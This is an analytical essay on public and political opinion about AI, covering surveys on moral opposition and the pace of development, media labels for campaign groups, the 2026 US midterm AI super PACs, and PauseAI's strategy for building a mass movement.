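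Anyone who rejects all AI should oppose every use on the list, including the least unpopular one, and at most 6% of that sample did. Even if all of them also thought AI was developing too fast, they would make up only about 9% of the Americans who told AP-NORC the same (6 ÷ 64). This calculation combines different surveys, and a person might reject AI in principle but not oppose some harmless use of it. Still, the 6% would have to be a large underestimate for most people who say "too fast" to reject AI as such.

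If 44% of Americans oppose the most unpopular use of AI and 64% say AI is developing too fast, then at least 20% say it is developing too fast but don't oppose even that use. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, one of the psychologists, stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority.

The team also tested whether moralization affects behavior. They invited participants from two of the surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had moralized AI more in the earlier survey used it less. Each additional standard deviation of moralization, a common unit of distance from the average, was associated with 42% less use. If someone with an average score used AI for 10 pieces of work, someone one standard deviation above would use it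 for about 6.

This is impressive because some participants had filled in the questionnaire more than a year and a half earlier, and it shows that their answers reflected something lasting. But the task measured abstention, not support for a ban, and participants may also have doubted that the AI would grade well.

### What a latent factor can explain

Participants who opposed one use of AI more than average also tended to oppose the others more than average. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single latent factor described this pattern best. A latent factor is a quantity that statisticians don't observe directly but infer from how answers rise and fall together, much as teachers infer mathematical ability from marks in algebra, geometry and statistics.

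In its simplest form, the model describes person *i*'s answer about use *j* as

*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ*F*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *F*ᵢ is the person's general attitude, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly answers about that use depend on it, and *e*ᵢⱼ covers everything peculiar to that person's view of that use. When all the quantities are in standard units, the correlation between answers about two uses is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.7 for art and for legal tools, the correlation would be 0.49. The general attitude would also explain 49% of the variation in each answer, leaving 51% to other influences. So one factor can fit best while about half of what people think about a particular use has nothing to do with it. (The 0.7 is only an illustration.)

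The factor also describes differences between people, not between uses. One person may be more hostile than another to every use of AI, even though both accept AI translation and dislike AI romance. A single factor can therefore coexist with opposition that ranges from 6% to 44%, and with the large differences that Eriksson and colleagues found among 100 applications.

According to the earlier version, the single factor supports the idea that people form moral attitudes to AI first and find reasons for them later. The team also found that people who moralized AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. For instance, an opponent of AI art might cite water use or errors when the real objection is that art should come from people.

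Both findings have other possible explanations. People who distrust technology companies have a reason to be wary of all their products, and that distrust could come before any moral feeling. Respondents who answer the same questions about one use after another may also fall into a habit of giving similar answers. Some opponents may talk about harm in practical terms because they are worried about it.

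### What military AI adds

Jungherr and colleagues found a similar general attitude in their survey on military AI, a field few respondents knew well. They asked whether AI would bring economic growth, help governments plan and handle crises, help parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with threats to its existence. None of these questions mentions weapons, but people who saw such benefits were more supportive of the six military uses, and seeing them was the best predictor of support in the study. A single factor also described the answers about the six uses almost as well as two separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses. People seem to judge unfamiliar uses of AI partly by what they think of AI in general.

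A general dislike of AI explains the result for risks much less well. Jungherr and colleagues asked separately about mass unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. After controlling for other attitudes, they found that people who saw more of these risks were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what they had expected. If a single dislike of AI produced both the worries and the opposition, people who worried more should have been less supportive.

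Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents see dangerous AI as a strategic necessity. Belief in AI's power could also explain the result, because someone who thinks AI can transform society may expect it to be both dangerous and useful in war. They might also want companies to slow down but want the army to have the best AI available. People who were more willing to use military force were also more supportive of military AI, whatever they thought of AI in general.

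### Do people mean "no matter how great the benefits"?

Much of the case for moral opposition to AI depends on people predicting their own reactions. The method comes from research on genetically modified food, and Yoel Inbar worked on both subjects. Scott, Inbar and Rozin's *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016) found that 64% of Americans opposed the technology, and that 71% of these opponents agreed it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

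Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argued that people who agree with this statement misjudge their own reasoning. They reanalyzed the same data and found that perceived risk best predicted support for restrictions among the supposed absolutists, and that the connection was somewhat stronger for them than for other participants (a coefficient of 0.56 against 0.41). They also note that most people would forbid child prostitution whatever its benefits, although they condemn it because it harms children, so refusing to consider a hypothetical benefit does not show that harm is irrelevant. Their statistics are less convincing than this argument, because a person who already rejects modified food may call it risky for that reason.

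Five later studies tested the question itself. According to *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, most apparent absolutists did not understand the question or could not answer it validly. When the researchers clarified it and screened out people who could not give a valid answer, absolutism fell almost to zero. When helped to imagine a world where modified food was safe and useful, a majority of opponents were willing to welcome it in that world.

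The screening may have removed too many people. Committed opponents could be the ones who refuse to imagine safe modified food, and excluding them would make absolutism look rarer than it is. In Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, 93.1% of opponents in France and 87.4% in Germany still said they were insensitive to consequences. In the slides for a 2019 talk, Inbar, Scott and Rozin's *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, between 9% and 31% of absolutists changed their minds after reading a counterargument, depending on the argument. A reply to their moral objections worked best. Most absolutists kept their view, but it is less absolute than it sounded, since one argument changed the minds of nearly a third of them.

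The same doubts apply to AI. When someone says they would oppose AI companions even if these proved beneficial, they may mean that a machine should never take the place of a lover, or that they don't believe the companions could be beneficial. Moralization scores predict behavior in the grading task, but that result doesn't distinguish between the two meanings. The share of opponents who would keep their view whatever the evidence is probably smaller than the share who say they would, and nobody has measured the difference for AI.

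Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School wanted to separate objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which do not. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Their 2,357 American respondents accepted the automation of about 30% of occupations today, and of 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a human. Between 94% and 96% endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business.

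The share of occupations that people were unwilling to automate therefore fell from 70% to 42% with superior AI, which means better performance removed the objection for 40% of those occupations. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) concludes that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility, not ethical objections. That is too simple, since superior AI did not remove the objection for the other 60%. But the results are hard to reconcile with a dislike of AI regardless of its consequences, and the near-unanimous support for AI as a tool suggests that most respondents objected to replacing people, not to the technology.

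### Is opposition to pace part of the same attitude?

The factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found describes views on uses of AI, not on its speed. It is reasonable to expect some connection between the two, because a person who dislikes chatbots, AI art and AI lawyers has little reason to want more of them sooner, but the strength of that connection is unknown. If answers about pace had a loading of 0.8 on the general attitude, that attitude would account for 64% of the variation in them. With a loading of 0.3, it would account for only 9%.

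Questions about the pace of AI development raise issues that a question about AI art does not, such as competition with China, trust in legislators and the time workers need to retrain. Particular objections can also change while general attitudes toward AI stay the same, as opposition to local data centers did in the Annenberg surveys. Opposition to the pace of development could change in the same way, although data centers may be a special case because of their noise and electricity bills.

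Bullock and colleagues analyzed scales of support for slowing AI and for banning it. The same Americans answered both, so the results bear a little more directly on whether people who want AI slowed also reject it. Support for both rose with perceived risk. A general dislike of AI would explain this, but so would a sensible response to danger, since a person who thinks AI is risky has reason to slow it and to ban the worst of it.

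### A survey that could decide

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about pace, bans, particular uses and the conditions that would change their minds. Comparing the answers on pace and uses would show how much a general attitude toward AI can explain views on pace. The answers on bans would show how many people who want AI slowed also want it banned.

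The questions about conditions would need an experiment, because people are poor at predicting their own views. Researchers could ask a random half of the sample to suppose that a law required independent tests of every new frontier model and that the latest models had passed, then ask everyone whether development should slow down. Support for a slowdown should be much lower in the half that read about the law if opposition to pace is a separate, conditional judgment, but similar in both halves if it mostly expresses dislike of AI. Researchers would also need to ask whether respondents found the scenario believable, to avoid repeating the mistake that critics found in the work on modified food.

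The sample would have to be large because so few people reject all AI. If they make up 6% of the public, a survey of 1,000 people would include about 60 of them, with a margin of error for that group of roughly 13 percentage points. With 5,000 people, the margin would be a little under 6 points, before adjusting for weighting. Asking the same respondents again after a real law had passed would be even better, since they would no longer have to imagine the law.

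Data from the UK AI Compass survey may already answer part of this question, because the same respondents were asked about their use of AI, its pace and its regulation. Counting the users who said "too fast" would replace the minimum of 25% with the actual figure, and comparing their views on regulation with those of non-users would show whether the two groups want the same thing.

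## How the press, politicians and voters respond to campaigns on pace and regulation

Most people hear about campaigns for slower AI development or stricter rules from journalists and politicians, who often use one label for groups whose goals range from safety tests to ending AI. Someone who hears only the label can't tell which of these a group wants.

### "Anti-AI", "doomer" and "Luddite"

"Anti-AI" is the broadest of these labels. Fortune applied it to both groups in the headline of a story, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). It fits Stop AI fairly well, because the group would permanently ban general-purpose chatbots and all AI-generated text and images. It describes PauseAI poorly, because PauseAI would leave almost all existing systems in use.

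"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. The word describes a belief about the future, not what the person wants done about it. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in 2026, saying that colleagues there believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If that is true, some people who fear a catastrophe are building frontier AI. A parent who wants rules for children's chatbots, however, may not expect a catastrophe.

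People usually use "Luddite" to mean someone who fears new technology. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the original Luddites objected to the unrestrained introduction of technology, which disrupted their lives, and not to technology itself. He said they turned to violence after nobody listened. By this account, their complaint was closer to opposition to pace than to rejection of technology as such. But they also broke machines, so a group that holds only legal protests has good reason to dislike the comparison.

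The label "pro-AI" causes similar confusion. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) uses it for Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Anthropic is a major funder of the rival network, Public First, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Readers might still assume that Public First is anti-AI because it supports candidates who want to regulate AI.

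People can want more regulation and still be enthusiastic about AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the United States said the government had done too little to regulate it. Only about 90 respondents were that optimistic, so the figure is rough.

Some journalists blur the difference between opposing AI and opposing its pace within a single sentence. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that local politicians had won votes by campaigning "against AI, or at least for limits on its growth", though limits on growth are a much milder demand. Weigel's examples included Democrats who wanted companies to pay more for the energy their data centers use, a policy many supporters of AI could accept.

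A small change in wording can affect opinion. In the UK AI Compass survey, unfavorable views of "AI technology companies" outnumbered favorable ones by 24 percentage points, compared with 33 points for "US AI technology companies", according to *What the UK public thinks about AI*. Calling a campaign "anti-AI" may also change how people see it, though a test of company labels can't show by how much.

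### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to shatter the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

The suspect had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI said he had joined its Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One message from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to PauseAI, none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

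Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They had an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but nothing in Goldman's report contradicts their accounts. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when she began getting questions about the attack. She felt that people were smearing her organization, which does not use the Discord server for its own organizing.

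In November 2025, callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company then told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames the way campaigners talk about extinction. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, some young, anxious followers in search of a purpose will become radicalized, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She sees the November threats as an earlier warning.

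This is plausible, since a person who believes that everyone will soon die may conclude that ordinary rules no longer apply. But one suspect is weak evidence. Tens of thousands of people have signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and hardly any of them can have attacked anyone. The suspect might also have turned to violence over something else if he had never heard of AI risk.

The warnings could be true even if Weiss-Blatt is right about their effect. Campaigners who believe them can hardly keep quiet, but they can choose their words carefully and reject violence. Her criticism would also apply to the heads of AI companies who warn of catastrophe.

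Lubrano thinks it is easy to lump together everyone who warns about AI, and he distinguishes groups that want to eradicate technology through violence from those that want regulation or a pause. He recommends engaging with AI's critics instead of dismissing them as technophobes, because ignoring their concerns can lead to resentment and, in a few cases, extreme behavior. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argues that nonviolent campaigns give people "something other than violence to do".

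Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano both expect that a few frightened people may turn violent. They disagree about whether campaigns mainly increase the fear or give it a peaceful outlet. Campaigns could do both, and a single attack can't show which effect is larger.

The Fortune article reported that both groups had condemned the attack and included Lubrano's warning, but its headline mentioned only "anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack on Sam Altman". Elmore expects the public to get better at telling peaceful activists from violent individuals as it learns more about AI. That may take a while, partly because the names PauseAI and Stop AI are so similar.

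### Five arguments tested on the British public

The UK AI Compass survey tested five arguments for AI policy on its respondents, who listened to recordings in random order. As they listened, they rated persuasiveness by moving a slider from 0 to 100. The slider started at 50, and they had to move it at least once every two seconds so the researchers could see which phrases were persuasive. After each recording, respondents gave a second, more considered rating.

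| Argument | What it asks for | Average after 10 seconds | Considered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Safeguards now, to keep AI under human control | 53.9 | Above 67.1 |
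| Innovation and growth | A flexible approach with clear rules based on risk | 62.5 | 67.1 |

Innovation and growth had the highest average rating after ten seconds and the lowest after people had thought about it. On reflection, its rating rose from 65 to 75 among Market Optimists but fell from 64 to 61 among Alarmed Populists, the group most worried about AI.

The copyright argument accused technology firms led by American billionaires of using creators' work without permission. The steepest climb in the test came at the words "that's not progress; it's robbery", when the average rating rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds. Ratings of the regulator argument rose fastest when the speaker reached the proposal. Between 30 and 42 seconds, ratings from all six groups of respondents rose by 11 to 18 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest group shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

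The researchers conclude that an argument is most persuasive when it includes a culprit, a harm and a remedy. This makes sense, because a listener can picture a company using a songwriter's work and judge whether payment would be fair. The growth argument had no culprit or harm, so people had little to judge.

However, the five arguments differ in subject as well as structure. In the same survey, 70% wanted to restrict the use of copyrighted or public data to train AI, so the copyright argument may have done well because most people already agreed with it. A fairer test would give two random groups the same proposal and name a culprit to only one. The ratings also measure how persuasive an argument sounds, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

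Wording can divide people who agree on a proposal. The workers argument began with a patriotic passage about British workers, followed by an accusation that global corporations were replacing them. It scored 79.4 among Alarmed Populists but 69.6 among Hopeful Regulators, who use AI heavily and want strong rules. In the focus groups, several professionals supported the substance but rejected the opening. Farah, who works on digital inclusion for a Birmingham council, complained that the message was "written about us" and not for people like her. Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested mentioning workers in call centers, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms instead.

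### What the tests can say about a pause

None of the five arguments asked for a pause or a slower pace. The argument about long-term risk came closest. Its score was only 66.1 when the recording ended, the lowest of the five, but many listeners found it more convincing on reflection. Alarmed Populists gave it 77.

The focus groups were unimpressed by talk of losing control of AI. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the worries about computers failing in the year 2000. Freya thought people could just switch AI off. But the survey and the focus groups took place before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so the same warning might sound less far-fetched now.

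In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported immediately pausing the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so it has a stake in the result.

A larger limitation is that such a survey measures agreement with a proposal, not the effect of a campaign for it. To measure that, researchers would have to show a pause group's material to a random half of a sample and then compare the two halves' views. They could use the same method to test whether news of a blockade raises or lowers support.

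The British survey included a randomized experiment on the effect of naming a rival country. One-third of respondents were asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. Another third saw the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the last third saw "before China does" instead. The share who called it extremely or very important was 53% with the neutral wording, 63% when the question named the United States and 55% when it named China. With roughly 900 people per version, chance could explain the 2-point rise but is unlikely to explain the 10-point rise.

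Mentioning China raised the figure by 20 points among people who had voted in 2024 for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, and lowered it by 8 points among those who had voted Green. But only about 6% of respondents said they had voted Green, about 55 for each version of the question. The margin of error on a difference between groups that small is about 18 points, so the 8-point fall could easily be chance. The question was about building AI in the UK, so it is only indirect evidence of how voters would react to the argument that slowing down would help China.

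### Reining in billionaires

The British researchers also asked respondents whether they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers in driving growth. Overall, 63.5% chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1% to support business.

| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |
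| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |

Green and Reform UK supporters agree on very little else, so the researchers recommend presenting AI regulation as a way to limit the power of technology billionaires. This may work, but the question did not mention AI, and a Reform UK supporter can resent billionaires and still distrust regulators. The recommendation has some indirect support, because 68% of respondents thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and the argument that named billionaire-led firms got the highest rating.

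This approach suits campaigns for regulation better than campaigns for a slower pace. A person who objects mainly to billionaires owning AI might accept equally fast development under public ownership.

### An issue that few voters put first

AI has low salience, meaning that most people give it little weight when deciding how to vote, even if they agree with a campaign about it. When British adults named their most important issues, 29% said the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the National Health Service and 11% jobs. AI was in the low single digits.

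The results in the United States were similar. After the November 2026 midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI was the least common reason people gave for their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, which suggests that voters can want a crackdown on AI companies even when they choose a candidate over other issues, such as grocery prices.

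The British researchers think the low figure is misleading, because AI already affects the issues people name. They suggest telling voters, for example, that AI is why their insurance premium went up. When a focus-group moderator read out a scenario about insurers using AI to adjust prices, everyone believed it was already happening. This could be a good way to make AI matter to voters, but it does not show that AI influences their votes now. People who are angry about a premium may blame the insurer rather than AI.

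People who worry about AI are more politically active than those who don't. In the year before the survey, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter of each group had contacted their member of parliament. In contrast, 45% of Market Optimists had taken no political action. The petitions could have been about anything, so these figures show that people were willing to act but not that they were committed to AI as a cause.

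The low priority voters give AI matters less when a ballot question is about AI or something closely related to it. According to Mills, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that their terms ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Senator Sanders nevertheless cited the results when he called for a national ban on data centers, which goes much further than what most of these voters approved.

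Voters' complaints about AI may be partly about pace. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that voters were not very angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". This is one adviser's impression, but if he is right, a law against a particular product would do little to address these voters' concerns.

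### President Trump and the two parties

President Trump has resisted regulating AI as well as slowing its development. His administration has opposed binding safety rules, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes, and he has tried to stop states from passing their own. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

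Some conservatives also disapprove of Republican ties to the technology industry. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said in 2025 that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because the president's main AI adviser represented the interests of large technology companies. He wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners. After the midterms, Daniel Cochrane of the same institute said that Americans "reject the alliance of Big AI and Big Government", as McHugh, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*. The Republican consultant Evan Swarztrauber thought the Iran War mattered more to voters, though he agreed that the party's ties to the industry had not helped.

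The Democrats had not won the public's confidence on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month gave Republicans a small lead. The parties are so close that a difference in wording or sampling is enough to change which one is ahead.

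AI divides the parties less than other issues do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in each of eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

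People who agree that someone should regulate AI disagree about who should do it. In December 2025, Fox News found that 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The support for the industry is surprising given how many voters wanted a careful approach, but some may doubt that politicians understand the technology.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

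Leading the Future and Public First disagree mainly about how strict AI rules should be and whether federal law should override state laws. Neither network campaigns for a pause. NDTV Profit reported these figures shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
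| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of the time, and those backed by Public First won 59%. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI, and most of them would probably have won without its help, so the difference does not show that voters preferred light regulation.

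A clearer test came when Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. The industry won, but the race hurt its fundraising. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

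*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked group together spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Democrats there and in Ohio attacked their opponents over data centers and ties to big technology companies. But Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, so it is hard to tell how much these attacks helped.

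The industry's own campaign suggests that it doubted AI's popularity. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Texas candidate, did not mention AI and spoke only of "promoting American technology investment", according to Gold. Both networks also spent most of their money early. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Money may go further in primaries because they have fewer voters. Leading the Future gave a similar reason, saying that it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

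*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups had "won big". The first judgment seems fair, but the second is too generous, since seven of Public First's 17 candidates lost, including several Republicans. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* described the results for groups favoring stronger safeguards as mixed. The elections show that candidates could support AI regulation and win, but they did not directly test support for a slowdown.

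Politicians may have changed more than the totals suggest. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids". Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won decisively, accused technology executives in his victory speech of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. The British researchers recommend naming a culprit in extinction warnings, as Ossoff did.

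The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Hashim expected a law with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models within months, partly because Republicans had less reason to stay loyal to Trump after such a defeat. National Law Review expected hearings and demands for documents first, and warned that a veto or disagreements among Democrats could block many bills until after the 2028 election.

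## Whether a campaign for a pause becomes a campaign against AI

London had two protest marches about AI in late 2026. PauseAI UK led the March Against AI Extinction on November 21. Chris, a 33-year-old marcher, wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems because he feared that superintelligence could wipe out human life, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. On December 5 a newer group, Pull the Plug, led the March Against the Machines. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) reports that Jacqueline, a bookkeeper at that march, complained that AI was taking jobs, farmland and water while the wealth went to people at the top.

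Organizers who want a pause can recruit anyone angry about AI, including illustrators, office workers and people who live near data centers. That should bring a bigger crowd, but passers-by may conclude that the crowd opposes AI altogether. If organizers recruit only people who want a pause, the demand stays clear, but their marches may be too small for politicians to notice.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, tried to get both advantages in February. He kept a separate sign-up page, branding and list of demands about frontier development, as he explained in *Joseph Miller's quick takes*. He also observed that nearly everyone in AI safety likes broad coalitions in theory but has misgivings when the partners don't emphasize extinction.

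The February attendance below comes from Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, and the number of partners in December comes from LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026).

| London march, 2026 | Organizers | Attendance | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at its peak | A global pause on frontier research; binding citizens' assemblies on AI |
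| November 21 | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 (ETV Bharat) or "hundreds" (Yeni Şafak) | A pause on advanced AI |
| December 5 | Pull the Plug, with more than 30 partners | Hundreds | Regulation of AI; a halt to new data centers |

A campaign with a narrow demand can evidently draw a large crowd, but the news probably did more than the choice of partners to bring people out in November. PauseAI had been getting about 100 volunteer sign-ups a week after the attack on Hugging Face. It got 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

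### PauseAI's case for a mass movement

In mid-2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, two of PauseAI's leaders, argued for a mass movement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They think campaigners have already given politicians good arguments and detailed proposals, but that politicians lack a reason to act, because acting means fighting a rich industry and few voters write to them about extinction.

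They saw this in February at a conference they held in the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, told them that she agreed but could not act without more public support. One remark is weak evidence, and asking for public support can be a polite way to decline. But an Australian volunteer had a similar experience when an MP's staff said that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

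Da Rui and Fournes compare politicians to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. A full but ordinary restaurant is a safer choice than an excellent one that looks empty, because nobody gets blamed for following the crowd. A politician who is alone in warning of extinction takes all the blame if the warning looks foolish. If thousands of constituents have already said the same, the politician risks much less.

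They list five conditions for a pause:

- a public mandate that politicians can see
- agreement among experts and other influential people
- political will in several major powers
- a legal and technical plan that is ready to use
- people prepared to act quickly when some event makes a pause politically possible

They believe a movement can supply the mandate, the political will and the readiness, while experts and policy groups supply the rest.

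They argue for a single demand because, in their view, people can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". A pause is easy to explain, and people can easily tell when they are being offered less. They treat a pause as a means to prevent catastrophe and say they would support a better means if one appeared. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, agreed with most of this but thought other ways of presenting the idea would be more palatable to policymakers than the word "pause".

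The same commenter pointed out that the US government had banned an AI model, Fable, without any visible public pressure. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but replied that another administration could undo such a decision just as quickly, and that a treaty binding a powerful industry needs more lasting support. This is a good answer for a treaty but a weaker one for smaller measures. By PauseAI's own account, its Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators of the EU's AI Act, to suggest restricting development beyond certain levels of capability, and he had no mass movement behind him.

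PauseAI operates mainly in Europe and Australia, but the companies it wants to stop are mostly in the United States and China. One commenter guessed that a treaty started by American policymakers is three times as likely to succeed as one started by Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the number. The Australian volunteers answered that smaller countries can propose a treaty without the United States or China seeming to surrender to the other.

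### Who joins, and why

Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that a mass movement may drift, polarize or turn anti-AI and end up doing more harm than good. They argue that this would happen only without planning, and say they have planned for it. National branches sign a charter and use the PauseAI name under a license that the central organization can revoke. Members sign a code of conduct, and important press requests go to a central communications director. Warning signs include journalists who call the group Luddite and supporters who describe themselves as against technology.

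The rules on what a branch can say in public don't control why people join. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI, and said there was a real risk of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle". When somebody raises data centers, the Australian branch tries to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction.

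That estimate is one organizer's impression of people's motives in one country. A graphic designer who joins because of lost commissions may sincerely want a pause, since it would slow the development of models that compete with her. She might also accept a settlement that does nothing about superintelligence, such as payment for the use of her work, and then leave. The movement would look united until a government offered such a settlement.

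Others join PauseAI with high hopes for technology. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that Laiba Rehman, a volunteer, studied biology alongside her astrophysics degree because she wanted to cure death, and that she still sees AI's potential. Recruits' concerns don't always match their group's focus. Emma, a bartender who helped Pull the Plug disrupt a technology industry dinner in London, had joined after spending a summer alarmed about catastrophic risks, although the group concentrates on present harm.

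Some of the drift may begin with the organizers. PauseAI's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. In France it brought in six partner organizations and led to demonstrations in three cities, but those numbers don't show whether the recruits later care about extinction. In London, an attendee who wanted to support PauseAI complained that one of its representatives had given a speech without mentioning extinction.

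### What happened at the London assembly

After the February march, participants held a citizens' assembly, a discussion meant to gather the public's views on an issue. Da Rui and Fournes cite it as evidence that a broad movement can come to share a narrow demand. They write that people who came because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord".

The attendee who missed extinction in the speech denies this. People sat at tables in groups of about eight and described their worries. One person from each table summarized them, and somebody combined the summaries into a longer list. Extinction was on that list because some people had arrived believing in it. In this account, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organizing groups had agreed to demand a pause before the march began.

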